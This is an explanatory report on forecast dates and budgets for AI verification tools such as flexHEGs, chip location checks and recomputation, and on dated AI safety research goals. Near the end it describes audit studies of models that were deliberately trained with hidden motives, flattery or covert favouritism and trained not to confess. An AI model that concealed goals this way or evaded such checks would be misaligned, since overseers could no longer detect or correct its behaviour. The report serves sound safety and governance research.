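# Forecasting the cost and deployment timelines of unbuilt AI safety and verification tools

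## What an AI verification tool is, and what a forecast of one must state

An AI verification tool is a device, program or procedure that lets one party check another's claims about how it develops or uses AI. The parties may be two governments with an agreement, a regulator and a company, or a company and its customers. A typical claim is that a data centre is only answering users' queries and not training a new model, or that the model on sale is the one that passed a safety test. Engineers have finished a few such tools, but most of the rest are designs or laboratory parts, so anyone who proposes rules that depend on them has to say when they will be ready and what they will cost.

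*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives one such forecast of three years and about $30 million for verification hardware on AI chips. The programme would end with a prototype for industry to develop further, and the budget leaves out manufacturing and fitting the hardware, so these figures are not the date and price of a finished tool.

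### Kinds of tool

A verifier has to know where the chips are before checking what they do. With a chip registry, owners tell a regulator which AI chips they hold and where, and inspectors visit to count a sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes a remote check, in which servers at known locations send a signal to a chip and time its reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, the secret number it uses to sign its replies, because another machine could then answer in its place.

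A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and checks what the chip is doing. An interlock puts this processor on the chip's data path, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the rest of the machine. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and disables the chip. The $30 million programme would develop this hardware.

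Network taps and power meters are simpler in principle. A tap copies the data passing between chips, a meter records the electricity they draw, and the verifier compares both with the operator's declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, finds that some versions could go onto existing chips, while the strongest taps need redesigned hardware around the chip. It also counts flexHEGs as a kind of network tap, so two forecasts for "a flexHEG" may be about different devices.

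Recomputation means re-running a sample of declared AI workloads to check that they match the declaration. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a scheme in which the operator's hardware issues a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing them. The workloads are checked later in a secure data centre that both sides oversee. The sample can be small. If 1% of the declared pieces of work are false, and a re-run always exposes a false one, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

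Cryptographic proofs would not require a shared building or a special chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can show mathematically that a computation ran as declared without revealing the model or the data. IFP calls the computing needed to produce such a proof "egregiously expensive" for AI.

Safety research tools, by contrast, are methods for finding or fixing dangerous behaviour in an AI model. They include interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, and automated auditing, in which one AI system searches another for harmful or hidden behaviour. Verification depends on this work because a verifier may be able to confirm that a company ran the agreed test on the agreed model, but still learn little about the model's safety if the test misses dangerous behaviour.

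Some checks, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, need no new technology and are available now. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical inspection can often replace a missing device. An agreement may therefore still be possible when a tool is late, but it may be more intrusive, with foreign inspectors inside data centres, which governments and companies will be slower to accept.

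### From research result to deployment

A research result shows that a method can work in principle. A prototype is a working model in a laboratory, a pilot is a trial in a real facility, and deployment means routine use across the facilities the tool is meant to cover.

People in the field use these words more loosely. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo uses "pilot" for a recomputation system it is building with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. By the definitions above, this is a prototype unless the rack is in a data centre in normal operation. The same post describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team (specialists who try to defeat the tool) controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Any schedule should include such attacks, because a verification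 tool has to work against an owner who may want it to fail.

The technology readiness level (TRL) scale, which came out of NASA, divides the road into nine steps.

| TRL | What the developers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principle |
| 2 | Worked out a concept and a use for it |
| 3 | Shown by experiment that the critical function works |
| 4 | Made the components work together in a laboratory |
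| 5 | Made the components work together in a relevant environment, one that resembles the conditions of use |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the operational environment |
| 8 | Completed the system and qualified it through tests |
| 9 | Proven the system in operation |

The "AI inspector" that IFP outlines in a later report on automated AI research belongs near level 2. A trusted AI system would read the other side's secret files, answer only the question at issue and then wipe its memory. Amodo's rack would reach about level 4 once it runs. Confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's recent chips that shields code and data from outsiders while the chip works on them, is at level 9 because it is already a commercial product.

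That last rating depends on the use, though, because a readiness level means little without knowing which attackers the tool must withstand. Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough for checks on commercial models, but warns that its designers did not have attacks by great powers in mind. For a treaty between the United States and China, the operational environment includes a hostile intelligence service, so the same feature has a much lower readiness level.

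IFP's three-year programme aims for TRL 5–6, which would leave three or four levels to go. Even level 9 is not deployment in the sense used here, because the scale measures how mature a tool is, not how widely it is used. A tool can be proven in one building while thousands of others lack it. Scher and Thiergart separate the two when they discuss a flexHEG that reports a chip's location, allowing one to two years for development and another year for mass production and retrofitting existing chips.

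### Four costs

The $30 million is a research and development cost, covering salaries, design work and test equipment. According to IFP, a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototyping perhaps tens of millions. A team that had to buy such a cluster could spend most of a $30 million budget on it. IFP wants AI and cloud companies to donate hardware, but a budget that relies on donated hardware is not comparable with one that includes buying it.

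Unit price is what one finished device costs. Even a low unit price can add up to a large total. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated the world's stock of high-performance AI chips to be in the low millions, and manufacturers have shipped many more since. At a hypothetical price of $200 each, two million devices would cost $400 million, about thirteen times the research budget.

Installation covers the technicians, the secure access to the building and the hours during which expensive chips stand idle. It depends heavily on the tool's design. Someone has to handle every chip to install a sealed enclosure, but a firmware update (a change to a chip's built-in software) may not need a visit. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* gives priority to tools that work through a firmware update or fit onto existing chips, over tools that need a new generation of hardware.

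Running overhead is the electricity, staff and maintenance the tool needs after installation, plus the computing capacity lost to it. An operator who has to pay for re-running 1% of all work needs roughly 1% more computing for as long as the agreement lasts.

The balance among these costs differs from tool to tool. Cryptographic proofs would cost little to install but a great deal to run. A registry takes hardly any research but needs inspectors for as long as it operates. Comparing two tools on their research budgets alone would therefore leave out the costs of installing and running them.

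### What the numbers mean

Forecasters express uncertainty with percentiles. An outcome has a 50% chance of being at or below its P50 and an 80% chance of being at or below its P80. A team with a P50 of three years and a P80 of five years thinks the work has a 50% chance of taking longer than three years and a 20% chance of taking longer than five.

If a proposer says only "three years", the reader cannot tell which percentile that is, and the difference between percentiles grows when a tool has several parts. IFP lists four for its hardware: the processor, the enclosure, the interlock and a secure method of updating. Suppose a separate team builds each part and delays in one do not affect the others. If every team promises its P50 date, the chance that all four parts are ready by then is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If every team promises its P80 date, the chance is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Delays often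 share a cause, such as a late shipment of chips, which makes joint success more likely than these figures, but it would still be less likely than the 50% or 80% for each part alone.

A percentile also needs a start, an endpoint and a set of conditions. Suppose that in January 2027 a laboratory announces that a sealed power meter for AI data centres "will take three years". A journalist counts from the announcement and reports that the meter will exist in January 2030. But the laboratory meant that a prototype would take three years once funding arrived. The grant arrives in January 2028, so the prototype is due in January 2031. A treaty negotiator who wants meters in most data centres has to add a year for pilot trials and two years for manufacture and fitting, which moves the date to January 2034.

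Even the 2034 date assumes that a law will require data centres to accept the meter by the end of the pilot. It is therefore a conditional forecast, which holds only if a stated condition is met. Suppose that January 2034 is the P50 if the law passes, that the law has a 40% chance of passing, and that nobody would fit the meters without it. The chance of deployment by January 2034 is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. No later date would be an overall P50 either, because the chance of deployment cannot exceed 40%.

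Published forecasts depend on conditions this strong. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. That assumption is legitimate for engineers who want to know what is technically possible, but it is a mistake to quote Scher and Thiergart's dates without stating it.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways to arrive at the numbers. One, the inside view, builds an estimate from the plan's own steps. Scher and Thiergart take this view of the location-reporting flexHEG. They reason that it should take less time than a new chip because its processor can be much slower and simpler than a leading AI chip, and technicians can add it after the AI chip leaves the factory.

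The outside view is a way to forecast a project from how similar finished projects, called the reference class, turned out, rather than from the details of its plan. If those projects took on average one and a half times as long as planned, a three-year plan becomes a forecast of four and a half years. Choosing the class is the hard part, because a flexHEG resembles a commercial security chip in its engineering and an arms-control instrument in its politics, and those two kinds of project may have quite different records.

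### Why the dates matter now

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon take over AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They acknowledged that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The full text is reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

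*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the request, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The number of signatures later passed 1,300.

IFP reports that most promising verification technologies have yet to become working prototypes, and that by some optimistic counts "barely 50 people" in the world work on them. The report also cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation of AI research at 2028. If IFP's own three-year programme were funded in January 2027 and kept to schedule, it would deliver a prototype in January 2030.

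Some advocates of pacing want to begin much sooner. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published in November, proposes a cap on the share of computing that companies devote to making AI more capable, and models the plan with a start in January 2027. No new hardware could be ready by then. The plan relies on an independent auditor to check what companies disclose about their use of computing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues for this arrangement at greater length. Auditors would still have to make sure that no company was running prohibited work on computers the auditors could not see.

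A forecast date that depends on a federal mandate has to allow for political as well as engineering uncertainty. President Trump opposes pacing, and in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin doubts that the Congress elected in November 2026 could override a Trump veto. An override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

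## Published dates and budgets for AI verification tools

Published forecasts for AI verification tools come from a small circle of researchers, and most give a timeline but no cost. Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, give the broadest set of forecasts, with a range of years for each of several dozen tools. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates how long it would take to build flexHEGs into new chips and what an outside group would have to spend to develop one. IFP's essay proposes three years and about $30 million. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), by an Oxford-led team, gives a looser forecast for a whole system of checks on data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the maturity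 of 20 mechanisms and repeats other people's dates. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an early 2026 post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, gives one person's forecast of wide deployment.

Agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks because several share authors or sources. Onni Aarne co-wrote the flexHEG report and led a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Ansari and the blog both take dates from the CNAS report. Aarne and a colleague, Brass, also produced the only cost estimate for location checks. Aarne and Scher both co-wrote the Oxford report.

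| Tool | Forecaster | Time | Cost | Endpoint | Main conditions | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Scher and Thiergart | Under 1 year | Not given | In use | Worldwide political will like that after 9/11 | Low |
| Location checks by timed signal | Scher and Thiergart | 2–4 years | Not given | In use | Same | Low |
| Location checks in software | Brass and Aarne, cited by Ansari | "Near future" | Under $1 million over several years | Running network of servers | Chips already have suitable security features | "Feasible and relatively cheap" |
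| Recomputation | Scher and Thiergart | 1–5 years | Not given | In use | As for the registry | Low |
| FlexHEG, all designs | Scher and Thiergart | 2–5 years | Not given | In use | As for the registry | Low |
| FlexHEG beside the chip | Scher and Thiergart | Under 2 years | Not given | Tested design | As for the registry | "Likely" |
| FlexHEG inside the chip | Petrie and Aarne | 3.7–7.9 years | Not given | Older chips no longer useful at the frontier | Chip maker starts work; computing stock keeps growing | Rough estimate |
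| FlexHEG from an outside group | Petrie and Aarne | 1–3 years for the enclosure | $10–100 million | Working version for leading chips | Cooperation from chip makers or data centres to deploy it | Initial recommendation |
| Metering inside the chip | CNAS, cited by Ansari | 1.5–4 years, then 4 more | Not given | Widespread deployment | Leading chip firms do the work | Not given |
| Verification hardware | IFP | 3 years | About $30 million | Prototype at TRL 5–6 | Funding, talent and speed | "Could" succeed if "done correctly" |
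| Checks on data-centre computing | Harack and colleagues | "A few years" | "Major investments" | Rules verifiable at scale | Serious effort | "Appears to be possible" |
| Tamper-proof chips | Forecasting AI Futures | 6–12 years | Not given | Major data centres | Substantial funding; chip makers cooperate | "Quite uncertain" |

Forecast timelines for roughly the same kind of device, secure hardware that monitors an AI chip, range from under two years to twelve. Much of that gap exists because the forecasts use different endpoints.

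### What lies behind the MIRI ranges

For most tools, Scher and Thiergart estimate the time needed to design and deploy the tool and rate its feasibility as high, medium or low. A high rating means they know of no major technical hurdle. A medium rating means the tool needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably supply in a year. A low rating means the tool is a very difficult technical project or governments would be particularly unlikely to accept it.

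Tools with high ratings can still take years to be ready. Location checks rate high because the method is simple, but they take two to four years because a chip's private key has to survive physical attack by a state. Existing chips may not be secure enough, and better-secured ones would probably take at least two years to develop and test. Sensors that record a chip's power draw or network traffic also rate high, but they take one to three years because the world has millions of AI chips, and mass-producing enough sensors could take several months to a couple of years.

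A wide range can reflect different versions of a project as well as doubt about a single plan. The estimate for a data centre that both sides trust, where they could re-run sensitive work, is one to six years. A quick version could use strict limits on the information leaving the building and staff with little outside contact, which would be demanding for the governments involved. A slower version might need new chips with stronger security. The two ends of the range are therefore closer to estimates for two different projects than to a P10 and a P90 for one.

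These estimates depend heavily on a strong assumption about political will. Many of the tools would need thousands of people to put them in place, and Scher and Thiergart treat this as easy once governments want it badly enough, so the estimates mostly reflect research time. They call the estimates quick and preliminary, have low confidence in most of them, and describe their assumptions as "very optimistic".

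They give no costs, but their definition of medium feasibility implies a rough ceiling on the cost of the innovation. At an assumed $250,000 per person per year in salary and overheads, 200 experts working for a year would cost $50 million for one tool. Test equipment, manufacturing and installation would be extra.

### Why one report has two dates for a flexHEG

In their list of tools, Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years for a flexHEG. Elsewhere in the report, they write that engineers could probably design and test one version, which sits beside an existing chip, in under two years.

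The "under two years" estimate covers the time until a design has been tested, while "two to five years" covers the time until devices are in use. Scher and Thiergart allow one year for mass production and installation. Added to one or two years of development, that gives two to three years, the lower part of the longer range. The upper part allows for harder designs, including flexHEGs built directly into AI chips, which they expect to take perhaps three to five years.

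The report is consistent but easy to misquote. A minister who took "under two years" to mean working devices, and planned a treaty around that date, would be about a year early even if everything went to schedule.

### Building the hardware into the chip

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years is for a flexHEG built into the AI chip or its circuit board. They add together two periods. Changing the designs of all the leading AI chips might take one to four years. After the new generation goes on sale, older chips would stay useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a figure based on data about Nvidia's chips from the research institute Epoch AI.

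The design time is the weaker of these inputs. Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, and Petrie and Aarne mention sources who estimate that a major architecture change takes three years. Using three years instead of a range of one to four narrows the total to between 5.7 and 6.9 years. Replacement would take longer if the world's stock of AI computing power grew more slowly than it has, because old chips would make up a large share of it for longer. The total excludes any time before the manufacturer begins active work.

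CNAS reached a similar total in 2024. According to Ansari, it estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which counts the calculations a chip performs. Sufficiently wide deployment would take another four years, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

The blog Forecasting AI Futures cites a longer CNAS estimate of four to eight years to develop fully tamper-proof hardware. The blog subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres, and gets six to twelve years from early 2026. The two accounts of CNAS may refer to different levels of security, since CNAS considered three kinds of threat. But if CNAS's estimate of four to eight years already includes some deployment, the blog counts part of the replacement time twice.

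The blog's forecast is shorter for tamper-evident devices, a less demanding tool that shows inspectors if someone has interfered with it. These devices could be added to existing chips in three to eight years. They would be ready sooner because they rely on occasional visits to the data centre, which also makes them more intrusive. The author describes all of these dates as feasible, not likely, and adds about another year because chip companies will probably wait for governments to draft a policy.

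Petrie and Aarne also write that flexHEGs should be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which is a design requirement, not a forecast. They expected companies to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and thought AI development after 2030 might still run on the same hardware. If chip makers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the one to four years for changing chip designs would have ended between April 2026 and April 2029. New chips could therefore have met the requirement only in the earlier part of that range. Devices added to existing chips, or changes to firmware and software, would be quicker to deploy.

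### Two research budgets

The roadmap that Petrie and Aarne propose for an outside group would cost $10 million to $100 million and produce a working flexHEG for leading AI chips. It consists of four projects, followed by the work of integrating the results:

- a tamper-evident enclosure, which would take 2 to 10 person-years if engineers adapt existing methods;
- a trustworthy processor, which would take 12 to 44 person-years, including a study of existing network hardware that might do the job;
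- an accurate record of what a group of chips computes, at about 24 person-years;
- software that checks this record against agreed rules automatically.

The enclosure, the processor and the record would together take 38 to 78 person-years of work. At the same assumed $250,000 per person-year, that labour would cost roughly $10 million to $20 million. This excludes the cost of the checking software, the integration, manufacturing test chips and paying specialists to attack them. The upper end of the budget also leaves money for pursuing alternative designs in parallel, in case one fails.

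IFP's $30 million is near the lower end of this range. It would pay for 120 person-years, or 40 people for three years, if the programme spent nothing on equipment. The figure is therefore plausible for a research programme only if it gets its test hardware cheaply. IFP's essay gives no breakdown of the budget and no reason for choosing three years over two or five.

The essay leaves open how to organise the $30 million of work. It could be a programme in the style of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which would fund several competing teams. It could also be a Focused Research Organization, a non-profit set up to solve one technical problem within a fixed time. A single team can move faster and share its work more easily, but it has less to fall back on if its design fails. Competing teams reduce that risk but divide the money between them.

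IFP argues that separate academic grants would produce slow, scattered results with little relevance to the newest chips. It also wants the design to be open from the start, so that outside specialists can look for flaws and come to trust the device. Chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers would advise throughout to make sure the hardware fits their systems.

Once the prototype reached TRL 5–6, these companies would take over the problems of energy use, performance and maintenance. This handover is the weakest part of the plan. IFP argues that public backing is necessary because no company has the combination of skills, resources and incentives to develop the technology alone, yet the plan relies on those companies to finish it. IFP responds that a convincing demonstration and open standards would make their job easier. AI companies also want to protect their models from theft,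 and customers want to know which model they are getting. This commercial demand may be enough to bring a modest version to market, but it is a weaker reason to build a device that can resist a hostile government, which few customers need.

### Forecasts without a timetable

Harack and colleagues find that states could verify rules on data-centre computing "within a few years" with a serious effort. In a separate comparison, they judge that such rules are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. One scheme would need simple verification hardware in the data centres and another data centre, inspected by both sides, for running checks on secret data. Even after five years, Harack and colleagues expect detection of AI emergencies to be only "maybe" verifiable and rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to check.

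Harack and colleagues describe their assumptions as pessimistic, but the pessimism is about the problem the tools have to solve. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms will quickly get more out of the same chips, and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses. None of these assumptions adds delay to the schedule, which could still be far too optimistic. Their pessimism therefore need not put them at odds with Scher and Thiergart.

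Baker and colleagues list open problems in their RAND working paper but don't give dates for solving them. For network taps, researchers still need a way to show from the copied data that a group of chips ran only the declared work. For power meters, they need to predict how much electricity a declared workload should use, so that they can spot hidden work. Engineers also need to make tamper-proof enclosures for whole servers. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and device-based checks until researchers make substantial progress on such problems.

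Leaving out the dates is defensible. A firm can use experience with similar products to estimate how long an enclosure will take to manufacture, but no such experience exists for a method that nobody has invented. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to five years for recomputation covers both kinds of work, and invention could take up most of that time.

Ansari offers a partial substitute by sorting mechanisms into four tiers of readiness. Cloud companies' billing records and physical inspections are already deployable. Software-based location checks are near-term, at TRL 4–6. FlexHEGs and on-chip metering require further research, at TRL 2–3, and joint control of training runs by several governments is speculative. Where the sources disagree about a tool, Ansari uses the more conservative rating. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature, so forecasts for the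 easier tools are little help in predicting when a treaty could rely on technology alone.

### The position in late 2026

The present field is too small to develop all the medium-feasibility tools within the ranges in the table. IFP's 2026 count put the field at roughly 50 people, so a single tool that took 200 person-years would occupy all of them for four years. Scher and Thiergart rate more than a dozen mechanisms as medium-feasibility, although some share components and 200 person-years is an upper limit. If IFP's $30 million programme needed 40 people, it would have to hire most of the field or train newcomers first.

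Forecasting AI Futures reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 from two philanthropic funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. That is less than half the lower end of Petrie and Aarne's budget. At IFP's prices, the $4 million would buy one rack of advanced AI servers and leave less than $1 million for everything else.

In the same month, developers demonstrated an early flexHEG prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, which is one of the simpler things a flexHEG could do. It does not put a secure processor on the chip's data path, which the full design requires. By early 2026, according to Forecasting AI Futures, no flexHEG projects were active and progress appeared to have stalled. The author thinks this is because hardware security needs a lot of funding and may earn little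 revenue. Two startups were still working on parts of the problem. Tamper Sec was developing physical protection that fits onto existing servers, and Earendil was developing a mechanism that destroys hardware when someone tampers with it.

Work continues in the wider field of AI verification tools. The network taps in Amodo's recomputation system belong to the same family as flexHEGs in Baker and colleagues' classification. Amodo is also working on power analysis, on ways to erase a chip's memory, and on packet hashing, which gives each piece of network data a short fingerprint. Lucid Computing's testbed already runs on racks of Nvidia H100 servers in a research cluster. These projects address several of the problems that Baker and colleagues listed a year earlier.

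Neither company's description includes a completion date or a budget, so the projects cannot yet be used to check the published estimates. Amodo writes that developers still need guidance from companies and governments about which claims matter most. Some tools can verify only one claim, and a team that chooses the wrong claim could finish on time but build a tool that doesn't help verify a treaty.

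Another constraint is access to advanced AI hardware, which IFP calls a major bottleneck. IFP also points out that no organisation has a mandate to make sure verification tools can be deployed if governments need them soon. It recommends a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to fill this gap. The consortium would arrange shared test equipment and hold a competition in which each team gets a small cluster of chips and tries to break mock agreements without being caught. It would also coordinate a pilot data centre in which all the checks work together. Because the consortium is only a recommendation, the time needed to set it up comes before any development time in the forecasts.

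Location checking is further along. Ansari reports that Brass and Aarne estimated that several dozen servers around the world could support it for less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain a secure area that could respond to the servers' signals. According to Forecasting AI Futures, Nvidia "seems to have already implemented" location verification as an optional feature.

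If that is right, a basic version arrived sooner than the two to four years Scher and Thiergart forecast. But the feature is optional, so an owner can decline it, and there is no public evidence that it would withstand a state trying to extract the chip's key, which was the hard part of their forecast. The example does show that a tool can be developed quickly when it needs no new hardware and a government has an immediate use for it. American officials wanted to know whether exported chips were ending up in prohibited countries, and a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would have made location checks compulsory.

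### Missed dates and unmet conditions

None of the forecasts in the table has clearly failed, because almost every one depends on a condition that nobody has met. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a full-scale effort would take two years to produce a tested flexHEG design, which would have meant November 2026 if the effort had begun when they published. No government made such an effort, so the lack of a tested design in late 2026 is very little evidence about whether their estimate was good.

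A chip registry needs hardly any new technology, and Scher and Thiergart thought that governments could set one up in less than a year. Their forecast assumed a decision to require registries. That decision was still missing in April 2026, when Ansari classed registries as near-term instead of deployable.

The same applies to CNAS's dates, which assumed that leading chip firms would do the development. Chip firms had not led the work on tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware by early 2026, as Forecasting AI Futures notes. Judging by IFP's own publications, its three years have not started either. Its 2026 report still points to the $30 million essay for "a vision" of what such an organisation might look like, and separately urges DARPA to set up a verification programme.

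The forecast by Harack and colleagues is harder to judge because they don't define "serious effort." Fifty people and a few million dollars probably fall short, but the authors don't say what level of staffing or spending would start the five years. If the tools are still missing in 2030, a supporter can answer critics of the forecast by saying that the effort was never serious. Naming a minimum budget for a serious effort would settle the argument.

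The closest thing to a missed date is Petrie and Aarne's requirement for large-scale deployment by 2027. Developers will almost certainly miss that goal, because the field is still at the stage of single racks and research clusters. Companies are installing chips without flexHEGs in the data centres that Petrie and Aarne wanted to equip. Anyone who wants flexHEGs there later will have to retrofit them or wait for the chips to be replaced.

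A conditional forecast can be applied to a new start date. If a full-scale effort began in January 2027, Scher and Thiergart's range would put flexHEGs in use between 2029 and 2032. If chip makers began work in the same month, Petrie and Aarne's range for integrated hardware would run from about September 2030 to the end of 2034. These dates could be too late, because developers have learned things since the forecasts appeared that should save time, or too early, because more chips now need retrofitting.

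Forecasting AI Futures, unusually, attaches probabilities to dates. It gives a 50% chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be commercially available before 2030, but only about 15% without new government rules or coordination among allied countries. If such government action made the hardware certain to appear by then, the probability of action, p, would have to satisfy p + 0.15 × (1 − p) = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.41. If action only made the hardware likely, p would have to be higher. The 50% estimate therefore depends largely on how likely governments are to act.

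The author admits that these probabilities rest on intuition, because there are no clear trends or past cases to draw on. They can still be checked in January 2030 by seeing whether the hardware is on sale. The estimate of "a few years" of "serious effort" is harder to check, because people could still disagree about whether that much effort had been made.

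## Dates set for AI safety research, and what came of them

Organisations that set dates for safety research usually announce a goal with little or no estimate of the work involved. A goal is weaker than a forecast, because the people who set it may think they have much less than a 50% chance of meeting it. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive and a British government agency each set a large goal for 2027. Anthropic has also published a list of smaller dated goals since February 2026, and most of the results so far come from that list.

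### Four years for superalignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal, stated in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which put the deadline in July 2027. Superintelligence alignment means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as capable as a human scientist, called an automated alignment researcher, and use it to do much of the remaining work.

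OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold by 2027, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. The announcement didn't include the 2023 total, so outsiders couldn't work out how much computing OpenAI had promised. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute to the problem, so it could have counted computing used elsewhere in the company toward the 20%.

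Fortune (2024) reported in May that OpenAI had never given the team this computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI that month, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

OpenAI's goal included a test of success, which few such goals have. A solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. But in the announcement, OpenAI did not specify who belongs to that community or how many of them must agree. If it could not be highly confident in its solution, OpenAI hoped the findings would help others plan.

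The four years have not run out, so the goal is still open, but the plan to reach it with one team and a stated share of computing failed in 2024. That failure is weak evidence about whether four years was a reasonable estimate of the technical work, because the team had neither the promised computing nor the time. Unlike the hardware forecasts, which depended on governments or chip makers acting, OpenAI's plan depended on resources that OpenAI itself controlled, so its failure to provide them is harder to excuse.

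### Interpretability by 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He gave no budget and did not define "reliably", "most" or "model problems". "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. "Most" is especially hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems.

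In the same essay, Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, or roughly 2030 to 2035. That goal is more demanding than the one for 2027, but the gap between the dates also suggests that he wanted the tool by 2027 without expecting it by then. He thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Petrie and Aarne's 2027 date for flexHEGs was a target of the same kind.

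Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some idea of progress. It describes a method that turns a model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, into readable text. One copy of the model describes a state in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate.

Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An auditor using the method identified the motive 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data. Without the method, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability methods.

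That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditor still failed in about six attempts out of seven. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions can be wrong and that the method costs too much for large-scale monitoring. In earlier versions of this test, auditors using other tools had succeeded by tracing the odd behaviour back to the training data. Removing access to that data makes the test harder and more realistic, since the cause of a real problem may be rare in the data or absent from it.

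In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and had been trained not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as a success.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which was not an interpretability tool, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write varied passages for the target model to continue, with no access to the target's internal states. Interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models. They made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations.

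The 58.0% figure could generously be called "most", but few people would call it reliable, and it did not come from interpretability. The study may understate what the best auditors can do, because its investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic has also already put interpretability to practical use, applying its new method in safety checks on two leading models before their release. Still, Anthropic is very unlikely to meet the goal by 1 January 2027 on any ordinary reading of "reliably". Meeting it by the end of 2027 is possible but would take a large improvement.

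### A British programme that changed course

*Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in December 2027. The original aim on ARIA's programme page was to put an autonomous AI system to work in a critical physical setting, under the control of a "gatekeeper" that would give mathematical guarantees about the system's safety. This goal was fairly precise, because it would be clear by the end of 2027 whether such a system was operating.

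ARIA (2025) set aside £18 million, about 31% of the budget, as a grant to one organisation to develop the AI methods that the gatekeeper approach needed. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and asked applicants to propose their own milestones. The winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of the programme.

ARIA cancelled the grant in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. He also thought ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants.

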